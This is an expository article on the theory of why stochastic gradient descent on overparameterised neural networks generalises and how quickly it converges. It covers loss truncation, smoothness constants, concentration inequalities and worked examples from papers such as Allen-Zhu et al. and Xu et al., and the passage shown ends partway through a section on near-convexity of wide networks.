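# Generalisation and running time of SGD on overparameterised networks: truncated losses, smoothness and how the proofs work

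## What has to be proved: small loss on unseen data, within a stated time

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the algorithm behind most neural network training. At each step it takes one training example, or a small batch, computes how the network's error there would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro, but proofs that it succeeds on neural networks are far more recent. Such a proof has to establish that the trained network makes small errors on data not used in training, and that SGD reaches this result within a number of steps that can be stated in advance.

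In supervised learning the data are pairs $z=(x,y)$, where the input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and $y$ is its label. The training set holds $n$ such pairs, independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$. A loss $\ell(w;z)\ge 0$ measures how badly the network with weights $w$ does on the pair $z$. It might be the squared difference between output and label, or simply 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Averaging the loss in two ways gives the population loss $R$ and the empirical loss $\hat R$:

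$$R(w)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(w;z)],\qquad \hat R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w;z_i).$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, $R(w)$ is the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh example. Only $\hat R$ is open to inspection, and SGD works on it through the update

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t;z_{i_t}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $i_t$ a random index between 1 and $n$. The gradient on one example is a noisy stand-in for the gradient of $\hat R$; averaged over the random index, the two agree.

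After $T$ steps the population loss splits into two parts:

$$R(w_T)=\hat R(w_T)+\big(R(w_T)-\hat R(w_T)\big).$$

This identity is trivial, but it splits the proof into two parts. An optimisation argument has to show that $\hat R(w_T)$ is small, and a statistical argument has to bound the bracket, the generalisation gap, which cannot be determined from the training loss alone. Reducing one term can increase the other. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that a network that has taken no training steps has no generalisation gap, because its weights do not depend on the data, though such a network is useless for prediction.

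Often the natural yardstick is the best network available rather than zero. If $w^\star$ minimises the population loss over the comparison class, the excess risk is $R(w_T)-R(w^\star)$, and Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, split its expected value in the same spirit:

$$\mathbb E[R(w_T)-R(w^\star)]=\mathbb E[R(w_T)-\hat R(w_T)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(w_T)-\hat R(w^\star)].$$

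This step is valid because $w^\star$ does not depend on the sample, so its empirical and population losses agree on average. Suppose training reaches an empirical loss of 0.03, the gap is 0.05 and the best network has population loss 0.02. Then the population loss is 0.08 and the excess risk is 0.06. Whether 0.02 is low enough is a question of approximation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats as the third part of the classical theory, alongside optimisation and generalisation. Many proofs avoid that question by assuming that the labels come from a network in the comparison class, so $R(w^\star)=0$ and the excess risk equals the population loss.

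### Three limits on how fast a loss can change

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point, and SGD then moves away from that point. To bound the number of steps, we need a guarantee that this slope stays roughly right over the distance moved. Three standard conditions provide this guarantee, and a very small network illustrates all of them. The network has two layers with one linear neuron each and the same weight $w$ in both, so its output is $w^2x$. On the example $x=1,\ y=1$, the squared loss is $g(w)=(1-w^2)^2$, a W-shaped curve with minima at $\pm1$ and a local maximum at 0.

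A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $G$ if

$$|g(w)-g(w')|\le G\,\|w-w'\|.$$

In one variable, if we draw lines of slope $G$ and $-G$ through any point of the graph, the rest of the graph stays between them to the left and right of that point. For the W-shaped curve on $[-2,2]$, $G=24$ is enough.

It is smooth with constant $\beta$ if the gradient obeys the same kind of limit, $\|\nabla g(w)-\nabla g(w')\|\le\beta\|w-w'\|$. Proofs mostly use a consequence of this:

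$$g(w')\le g(w)+\langle\nabla g(w),w'-w\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\|w'-w\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is a parabola that touches the graph at $w$ and never goes below it. A full gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lands at the bottom of the parabola, so the loss cannot rise. *Second-Order Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the equivalent condition that the curvature lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ in every direction. The example has $\beta=44$ on $[-2,2]$.

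Second-order smoothness, with constant $\rho$, limits how fast the curvature itself varies: $\|\nabla^2 g(w)-\nabla^2 g(w')\|\le\rho\|w-w'\|$, where $\nabla^2 g$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The matching upper bound is

$$g(w')\le g(w)+\langle\nabla g(w),w'-w\rangle+\tfrac12 (w'-w)^\top\nabla^2 g(w)(w'-w)+\frac{\rho}{6}\|w'-w\|^3.$$

The constant $\rho$ bounds the slope of the plot of $g''$. At the top of the bump, the gradient is zero and the curvature is $-4$. Since $\rho=48$ on $[-2,2]$, the curvature must stay negative for at least $4/48$, about 0.08, on either side, so a point pushed slightly off the top keeps moving downhill. Proofs that SGD leaves such points rely on this third constant, but proofs that it converges to a point with a small gradient do not need it.

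All these numbers depend on the interval. Over $[-20,20]$ they become $G=31{,}920$, $\beta=4{,}796$ and $\rho=480$, and no finite constants hold over the whole line. Multiplying weights from different layers produces this growth even in the smallest networks. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) notes that in many machine-learning problems neither the gradient nor the matrix of second derivatives is Lipschitz. The textbook step counts therefore apply to a network only after someone restricts the weights or alters the loss.

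### Why the gap is hard to bound

For a network fixed before anyone collects the data, the gap is easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result on averages of bounded independent quantities, applies directly. If every loss lies in $[0,1]$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ the right-hand side is about 0.016. Neither the number of weights nor the depth appears in it.

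The inequality requires a network fixed in advance, which a trained network is not. The lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explain that the trained weights depend on all $n$ examples, so the losses $\ell(w_T;z_1),\dots,\ell(w_T;z_n)$ are no longer independent and the inequality does not apply to their average. Selecting a predictor by its empirical loss can be enough to break the guarantee. If a million predictors guess a binary label at random, each has population loss 0.5, and its empirical loss on 10,000 examples typically differs from that by about 0.005. The lowest empirical loss among the million will be around 0.476, a gap of 0.024, which is outside the guarantee. The gap is even larger for a lookup table that stores the training labels and guesses elsewhere, which has empirical loss 0 and population loss close to 0.5.

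One fix is to prove that the inequality holds for every network that training could return. The bound then loosens with the capacity of that set (roughly, how many different functions it contains), and it can require an absurd number of samples. Sutherland counts every setting of the bits in a 100-megabyte network as a separate predictor and finds that the resulting bound requires about 28 billion samples to get within 0.2 of the best achievable error with probability one half.

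An experiment turned this complaint about loose bounds into a sharper problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of each of its 50,000 training images with a random class. They then trained standard image classifiers on it using SGD, with the same settings as for the true labels. The accuracies below, in percent, come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay. "Fully connected" networks have no built-in image structure.

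| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels can only be at chance, but the training results surprised people. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones, and training also succeeded when the images were pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

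Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, at $n$ different points, and gives each point a hidden neuron that switches on just before it. Each neuron outputs zero on all earlier inputs, so the output weights can be set in order to match each label. For CIFAR10, cropped to 2,352 input values as in the experiment, this takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

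A bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the training settings and $n$ must also hold for random labels, where the small Inception network's gap is 0.90. The bound is therefore at least 0.90 for this network, which is too large to show that the gap on the true labels is only 0.14. A useful bound must also depend on something else, such as a property of the labels or of the weights that SGD reaches.

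Chatterjee and Zielinski show such an ingredient at work in a toy example, where a linear model with six weights trains on four examples. In the "real" data, each example has one feature of its own, and all share a sixth feature that predicts the label. In the "random" data, the shared feature carries no information about the label. Gradient descent from zero fits both training sets. On the real data, the four gradients add up in the shared coordinate, so its weight grows four times as fast as the others and ends at 0.8, while they end at 0.2. The model then predicts $-0.8$ for a fifth, unseen example with label $-1$. After training on the random data, it predicts 0. The weights that memorise the random data would also fit the real training set perfectly, so a small training loss cannot by itself explain why gradient descent finds the better solution.

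How far this kind of account extends to deep networks is disputed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that explanations based on a preference for "simple" solutions still lack a theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual network to its performance on new data. It also points out that if the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs with probability $q$, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$, however large $n$ is. With 10% noise, no proof can show that such a network has a gap below 0.1. Theorems that assume noiseless labels avoid this obstacle, which is one reason they are common and also a reason for caution in applying them.

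### Overparameterised compared with what

The networks in the table are overparameterised in the usual sense of having more parameters than training samples ($P>n$). Much of the theory instead compares the network's size with that of the target. In a teacher-student problem one network, the teacher, generates the labels, and another, the student, trains on them. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) is a current example, with $M$ neurons in the teacher and $N$ in the student. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, call the case $N>M$ over-realisable.

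A student network can be wider than its target without having more parameters than samples, and vice versa. With $d=100$ and no biases, a two-layer student of 50 neurons has 5,050 parameters. If it is trained on 100,000 samples from a 5-neuron teacher, it is ten times wider than its target but has far fewer parameters than samples. A 500-neuron student trained on 10,000 samples from a 1,000-neuron teacher has 50,500 parameters, about five times the number of samples, but is narrower than its target.

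*Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) proves that, if the output weights are bounded, a student network that exactly fits enough samples labelled by a teacher network also does well on new data, whatever the widths of the two networks. The required sample size depends on $d$, the depth and the target accuracy. Networks that fit random labels without generalising do not contradict this, because such labels need not come from a teacher with bounded output weights. But the result assumes the perfect fit and does not establish how long SGD would need to find it.

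### Polynomial time, and the order of a proof

"A stated time" usually means polynomial time. The number of samples $n$, the width $m$ and the number of steps $T$ must each be at most a constant times some fixed power of $d/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. Theorists write this bound as $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$. For $d=100$, $d^3$ operations is a million, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. But $d^{50}$ is also polynomial, and theorems often leave the exponent unstated, so a polynomial guarantee can seldom be used to predict training time.

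In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove a result of this type for deep networks that learn a narrower target network of the same general form. Under conditions on the target and the input distribution, a variant of SGD with $n$, $m$ and running time all $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$ reaches a population squared loss of at most $\varepsilon^2$, with probability at least 0.99. Their neurons square their inputs, so an $L$-layer network is a polynomial of degree $2^L$. Its output is unbounded on Gaussian data, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a bounded range, does not apply, and no finite $\beta$ holds for every input.

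The proofs first truncate the hidden-layer function $z^2$, replacing it during training with a function that equals it up to a threshold $B$ and is constant beyond $2B$. If the weight matrices also have bounded norms, explicit values of $G$, $\beta$ and $\rho$ follow for the empirical loss on a typical sample. These constants determine a safe step size and the number of steps needed to make the empirical loss small. The proofs then turn to the generalisation gap, which is also easier to analyse for the truncated network.

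The result so far applies only to the truncated network, so the last step is to remove the truncation. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the truncated and original outputs differ by very little on average, because hidden values beyond the threshold $B$ are rare. Raising $B$ makes the two networks agree more closely, but it also raises the derivative bounds and hence the step count. This trade-off is manageable for their input distributions because large values are rare enough that, with everything else held fixed, $B$ need only grow like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as the permitted difference $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

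## Truncating the loss so that rare large values do no harm

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap of a fixed network only if its losses lie in a known range, and some condition of this kind is necessary. For example, a network whose loss is one million on one input in a million and 0 on all the others has a population loss of 1. But about 90% of samples of 100,000 examples contain none of the high-loss inputs, so the empirical loss on them is 0 and they give no evidence of the gap.

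Concentration inequalities bound how far a sample average strays from its expected value. Their proofs usually start from the expected value of $e^{\lambda \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda>0$. This is finite for every $\lambda$ if the losses are bounded or light-tailed, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. A network's squared loss may meet neither condition. If the network's error is a standard normal variable $z$, the expected value of $e^{\lambda z^2}$ is $1/\sqrt{1-2\lambda}$, which is finite only for $\lambda<1/2$. If the network squares a normal input $x$, the loss grows like $x^4$ and the expected value is infinite for every $\lambda>0$. If the labels are occasionally huge, even the variance of the loss may be infinite.

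### What a cap costs

Truncation replaces the loss by $\ell_b=\min(\ell,b)$, which lies between 0 and $b$. Writing $(u)_+$ for the larger of $u$ and 0, we have $\ell=\ell_b+(\ell-b)_+$. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first part. Only one direction matters here, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$, and the capped empirical loss is never above the original one. For a fixed network, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

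$$R(w)\le \hat R(w)+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+\mathbb E\big[(\ell(w;z)-b)_+\big].$$

The middle term is a sampling error that grows in proportion to $b$. The last term is the bias, the expected loss above the cap, and it shrinks as $b$ grows. For standard normal errors, squared loss, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two terms are:

| Cap $b$ | Sampling error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
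| 4 | 0.0192 | 0.0795 | 0.099 |
| 9 | 0.0432 | 0.0050 | 0.048 |
| 25 | 0.1200 | 0.000001 | 0.120 |

Raising the cap $b$ by a small amount increases the sampling error by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ times that amount and reduces the bias by $P(\ell>b)$ times that amount. The sum of sampling error and bias is smallest when these two factors are equal, which happens when the loss exceeds the cap with probability 0.0048. The best cap is therefore about 8, which gives a sum of 0.047.

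With normal errors, the bias falls very fast as the cap $b$ rises. If we know only a bound on the second moment, $\mathbb E[\ell^2]\le\sigma^2$, then the inequality $\ell-b\le \ell^2/(4b)$ shows that the bias is at most $\sigma^2/(4b)$. Balancing this against Hoeffding's term gives a cap of order $n^{1/4}$ and a total error bound of $\sigma\,(\ln(1/\delta)/(2n))^{1/4}$. A hundred times more data reduces this bound by a factor of only 3.2.

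The fault lies with Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every loss as if it might often be near $b$. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance $v$ of the capped loss as well:

$$\mathbb E[\ell_b]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_b(w;z_i)\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The cap now appears only in a term of order $1/n$, so it can be much higher. With $v\le\sigma^2$ and a cap of order $\sqrt n$, the two terms and the bias sum to at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. A hundred times more data reduces this bound tenfold. If we use only the second moment of the squared normal error, which is 3, the bound at $n=100{,}000$ is 0.12 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.023 with Bernstein's. If we also use the exact bias and the variance, which is at most 2, a cap of 25 gives a total of 0.014 instead of the 0.120 in the table.

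These figures all apply to a network fixed in advance. For a trained network, the sampling term must be replaced by a bound that accounts for the network's dependence on the data, and the bias must be small for every network that training could return.

### Where to put the cap

We can cap the loss at $b$ in the analysis alone and still run SGD on the original loss. The final claim then also concerns the original loss, but proving it requires a bound on the expected excess of the loss above $b$.

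Capping a network's output or activations changes the network, so the result at first applies only to the capped version. Capping the output can be harmless, because if all labels lie in $[-B,B]$, clipping the output to that interval never increases the squared loss and keeps it at or below $4B^2$. With a capped activation, such as the truncated quadratic in *Backward Feature Correction*, a further argument is needed to extend the result to the original network.

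Training on the capped loss is the most invasive choice, because it changes the gradients SGD follows and therefore the weights it reaches. Suppose a constant prediction $c$ has to fit labels that are 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01. The expected squared loss is lowest at the mean, $c=1$. Capping the loss at 25 moves the minimum to $c=0$ and creates a spurious local minimum at $c=100$. Between 5 and 95 the capped loss is flat, so SGD does not move. The minimum at $c=0$ ignores the labels of 100, which is an improvement if they are recording errors but a mistake if they are real.

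### A cap that exists only in the proof

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, use the first option. Their targets have $k$ outputs of the form

$$f_r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_{r,i}\,\phi_i(\langle u_i,x\rangle)\,\langle v_i,x\rangle,\qquad r=1,\dots,k,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unit vectors and $|a_{r,i}|\le1$. Inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate of $1/2$. If every $v_i$ picks out that coordinate, the target is an ordinary two-layer network with $p$ neurons. Each $\phi_i$ must have a power series $\sum_j c_jz^j$ with small coefficients, and the measure of its complexity that governs the number of samples is

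$$C_s=C^*\sum_j (j+1)^{1.75}|c_j|,$$

with $C^*$ a large constant. A second, larger measure, which penalises high powers far more heavily, governs the width. The exponential, the sine and low-degree polynomials are cheap by both measures. The ReLU, the function $\max(z,0)$ that most practical networks use, falls outside the useful range, because a smooth function within $\varepsilon$ of it can have complexity exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

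SGD trains only the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons. The output weights and biases keep their random initial values. The loss must be convex in the network's output and Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. The paper counts squared loss with bounded labels as an example, although the slope of that loss is bounded only when the network's output is also bounded.

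Let OPT be the lowest population loss of any target in the class. Apart from the normalisation of the inputs, the theorem assumes nothing about the data distribution, and OPT may be positive. Suppose that $m$ exceeds a certain polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the larger complexity measure, and that $n$ exceeds one in $1/\varepsilon$ and $C_s$, up to powers of $\log m$. Then, with high probability over the initial weights, SGD with step size of order $1/(\varepsilon km)$ satisfies

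$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(w_t)\Big]\le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for}\qquad T\approx\frac{C_s^2\,k^3p^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

again up to powers of $\log m$. A network from a randomly chosen step therefore has expected excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$. "Overparameterised" here means wider than the target. Since each step uses one example, SGD never uses more than $T$ samples, and this number depends on the width only through $\log m$. Going from ten thousand neurons to a hundred million multiplies the number of weights by ten thousand but only doubles $\log m$.

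The theorem describes how the requirements scale, but its constants are too large for it to be a practical guide to how long to train. The paper suggests $10^4$ as a value for $C^*$, and the theorem requires $\varepsilon<1/(pkC_s)$. Under these conditions, the expression for $T$ exceeds $10^{18}$ even for one linear neuron, $\phi(z)=z$.

The proof truncates the loss when it moves from the training examples to fresh ones. Each neuron moves only a short distance during training, so for any one input the loss stays below a level $b$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ (times powers of $k$, $p$, $\log m$ and $C_s$) with probability at least $1-e^{-c\log^2 m}$ over the initial weights. Adding up the failure probabilities extends this bound to all $n$ training examples. It doesn't extend to every possible test input, since there can be infinitely many, so the loss is not bounded by $b$ and the standard theorems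 don't apply.

The proof caps the loss at $b$. This leaves the empirical loss unchanged, because the loss on every training example is already below $b$. A Rademacher complexity bound then shows that the capped population loss is close to the empirical loss. For nearly all initialisations, the uncapped loss exceeds $b$ on only a tiny fraction of test inputs, and on these it is at most polynomial in $m$. Capping therefore lowers the population loss by at most a polynomial in $m$ times a probability that falls faster than any power of $m$. With $m=1{,}000$ and $c=1$, for example, this probability is about $2\times10^{-21}$, so even if the loss could reach $m^3=10^9$, the product would be only $2\times10^{-12}$.

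Because the cap $b$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$, the sampling error is of order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. Bringing it down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, more than the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps of SGD. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a longer argument that reduces the number of samples to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ but do not present it.

Their three-layer theorem covers compositions of smooth functions and guarantees a population loss of $(1+\gamma)\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ for any constant $\gamma$ up to $1/4$. It requires SGD to be modified with added noise, weight decay and an explicit penalty on large weights. If the algorithm also randomly flips the signs of neurons' weight changes, the number of samples needed again depends on the width $m$ only through logarithms. Without the flips, the proof needs at least $m^{3/2}$ samples, which can still be fewer than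 the network's roughly $m^2$ weights.

### Training on a truncated loss

When labels are unreliable, capping the loss only in the proof is not enough, because SGD still fits the outliers. In *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) replace $\ell$ during training with a smooth function $\phi_\alpha(\ell)$ whose slope is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as the loss grows. Their main example is $\alpha\ln(1+\ell/\alpha)$, which is not strictly a cap because it keeps growing, though slowly. It multiplies each example's gradient by $1/(1+\ell/\alpha)$, so the gradient of an example with loss $9\alpha$ shrinks to a tenth of its size. Gradient clipping, by contrast, shortens only gradients above a set length.

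Suppose the second moment of the loss is at most $\sigma^2$ for every model in the class. For squared loss and bounded predictions, this requires the labels to have a finite fourth moment. Xu and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess risk, measured in the original loss, of the model with the lowest truncated empirical loss. The bound is a capacity term of order $n^{-1/2}$ plus $2M\sigma^2/\alpha$, where $M$ is a constant of the truncation function. If $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt n$, like the cap derived above from Bernstein's inequality, the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms.

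The result does not show that truncation helps, because it also covers $\alpha=\infty$ (no truncation), and the authors say they cannot quantify how much a finite $\alpha$ reduces the capacity term. The result also concerns the exact minimiser of a non-convex function, which SGD may never find.

Their theorem for linear models is more informative on both counts. It covers any point with a nearly zero gradient that lies within some distance of the true weights, and SGD finds a point with gradient norm below $\epsilon$ in a number of steps of order $1/\epsilon^4$. The leading term of the error in the weights is of order $\sqrt{\alpha d\log d/n}$, so reducing $\alpha$, which truncates more strongly, tightens the bound until $\alpha$ becomes too small for the noise. If $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error still goes to zero, even for some noise whose moments grow with the sample size.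 For deep networks, the theory gives only the number of steps SGD needs to reach a small gradient, and only if the loss is smooth and Lipschitz continuous in the weights.

The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. Xu and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks to forecast weekly online sales, using 564,000 to 589,000 training examples and choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation. Truncation lowered the test error in all 16 comparisons (four weeks, two levels of aggregation, two losses). It reduced mean squared error by 14% to 64%. However, sales data are a favourable case, and these results provide little evidence about tasks where the rare large losses contain the important information.

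Truncation can also help when the labels are correct. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) study training data grouped into bags of $k$ examples, where the learner sees every input but only the average label of each bag. Their loss for a bag squares the difference between the total of its labels and the predicted total, then divides by $k$. This difference is typically of order $\sqrt k$, which gives a loss of order 1, but both can reach order $k$. Setting the squared term to zero for the rare extreme bags reduces the range of the loss to a logarithm and introduces a bias smaller than the target excess risk $\varepsilon$. The number of examples needed then grows like $k/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an earlier method. The proofs cover finite classes of models and, for SGD, linear predictors.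 Busa-Fekete and colleagues left the clipping out of their neural network experiments because it added a constant to tune and training worked well without it.

### Bounds that need no cap

For an upper bound on the population loss, truncation is sometimes unnecessary. Losses are nonnegative, so $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ never exceeds 1 and its average is always finite. From $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2/2$ for $u\ge0$, the usual argument gives, for a fixed network and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

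$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the example with normal errors, the last term is 0.017. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) extends this to all networks in a class at once and replaces the bound on the loss with a second-moment bound. A weaker version allows infinite variance, as long as some moment of order above 1 is finite. The proof must then bound that moment for every network in the class, which for deep polynomial networks can be as hard as bounding the tail.

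*Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) bounds the generalisation error using the Wasserstein distance between the data distribution and the sample, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If a loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two data points, its population and empirical averages differ by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. This holds for all networks simultaneously, so it still applies when the weights depend on the sample. Nguwi and Privault bound $K$ using the size of the weights that SGD can reach.

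The drawback is that samples fill a high-dimensional space very slowly. The Wasserstein distance shrinks like $n^{-1/(d_{\rm in}+d_{\rm out})}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d_{\rm in}$ and $d_{\rm out}$ are the input and output dimensions, which must sum to at least 5. For a total dimension of 11 and a million samples, this factor is about 0.28, and halving it takes 2,048 times as many samples. For the cropped CIFAR10 images of the random-label experiment, the factor is 0.995.

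Nguwi and Privault also prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but only for data independent of training. The result bounds the error of an estimate on a held-out test set and cannot rule out overfitting. Their simulations, with 100 input dimensions, 1,000 neurons and up to 5,000 samples, give fitted exponents of $-0.51$ and $-0.54$, in line with this rate. But the constants are so large that, when both layers train, the formula gives a bound of about 13,000 at 5,000 samples, for labels between $-1$ and 1. They did not simulate the dimension-dependent bound, which they describe as not sharp.

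The method is also limited to data in a ball of radius 1 and to Lipschitz losses, which include the absolute error but not squared error on unbounded outputs. Under these assumptions, the loss of any given network is bounded, but the size of the weights has no fixed limit.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. They grow with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ between $Q$ and a distribution $P$ chosen beforehand. For losses between 0 and 1 the generalisation gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes an extension to losses whose tails fall exponentially. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lets the bound on the loss differ from network to network, with no common limit. Its result includes an exponential average over networks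 drawn from $P$, which can be infinite if $P$ gives too much weight to networks with large losses. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026) states a Bernstein-type version for capped losses, in which the variance is at most the cap times the training loss. For a network that fits its data perfectly, only the term of order $1/n$ remains.

### Common errors

- A bound that holds with high probability for each fixed input is not a bound for all inputs at once. It covers the training set after adding up the failure probabilities, but the population loss needs a cap and a separate estimate of the excess.
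- A small probability of exceeding the cap does not make the bias small. In the example that opened this section, the probability is one in a million and the bias for any moderate cap is almost 1.
- Some proofs assume a loss that is both convex and bounded for all outputs. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out, only a constant function is both.
- Familiar losses can be mistaken for bounded ones. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, give the hinge and Huber losses as examples of bounded losses. Both grow linearly as the error grows, so they are bounded only if the outputs and labels are.
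- Setting $b$ to the largest loss in the training set makes the cap depend on the data, which Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities do not allow. A safe alternative is to fix a list of caps in advance, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to some limit, and divide $\delta$ among them.

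## Bounding how fast the loss and its derivatives change

A cap limits how large the loss can be. To count SGD's steps, a proof must also limit how the loss changes as the weights move, using the constants $G$, $\beta$ and $\rho$. For a network, these come from the chain rule. Let $f$ be the network's output and let the loss be half the squared error, $\ell=\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

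$$\nabla\ell=(f-y)\,\nabla f,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

So it is enough to bound the error $f-y$ and the derivatives of the output. This calculation fails for a hard cap $\min(\ell,b)$, because the slope jumps to zero where the loss crosses $b$, and no finite $\beta$ bounds its rate of change there. Truncations meant for training are therefore usually smooth.

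### A two-layer network worked in full

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, carry out the calculation for two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations. With tanh as the activation, their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^m u_k\tanh(\langle w_k,x\rangle),\qquad u_k=\pm1,\quad \|x\|=1.$$

Training changes only the hidden weights $w_k$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $w_k$ is $u_k\tanh'(\langle w_k,x\rangle)\,x/\sqrt m$. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, each neuron adds at most $1/m$ to the squared length of the full gradient. There are $m$ neurons, so $\|\nabla f\|\le1$.

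Each $w_k$ affects only neuron $k$, so all mixed second derivatives between neurons vanish and $\nabla^2f$ is block diagonal, with $m$ blocks of the form $u_k\tanh''(\langle w_k,x\rangle)\,xx^\top/\sqrt m$. Its norm is the largest of the blocks' norms. The second derivative of tanh is at most $4/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.77$ in size, so $\|\nabla^2f\|\le0.77/\sqrt m$. Similarly, the third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in size, so that of $f$ is at most $2/\sqrt m$.

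Putting these bounds into the chain rule gives the constants of the loss wherever the errors are at most 2:

| Constant | Bound | With $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | $2$ | 2 |
| $\beta$ | $1+1.54/\sqrt m$ | 1.015 |
| Lowest curvature | $-1.54/\sqrt m$ | −0.015 |
| $\rho$ | $6.3/\sqrt m$ | 0.063 |

The same bounds hold for the empirical loss, which is an average of such terms.

Careless intermediate bounds can make the estimate of $\beta$ far too large. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) bounds the gradient's Lipschitz constant one neuron at a time and then combines the bounds. One intermediate quantity is the Lipschitz constant of $f(x)\tanh'(\langle w_k,x\rangle)$. For the network above, that paper's formula gives about 7,800, while differentiating the product directly gives 78. The first value is larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$, and the same overestimate in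 $\beta$ would make the safe step size a hundred times smaller.

### Why the loss of a wide network is nearly convex

A function is convex if its curvature is nowhere negative, and gradient descent on a convex function cannot get stuck at a stationary point that is not a global minimum. The term $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ in $\nabla^2\ell$ never contributes negative curvature, so any negative curvature comes from the other term, $(f-y)\nabla^2f$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

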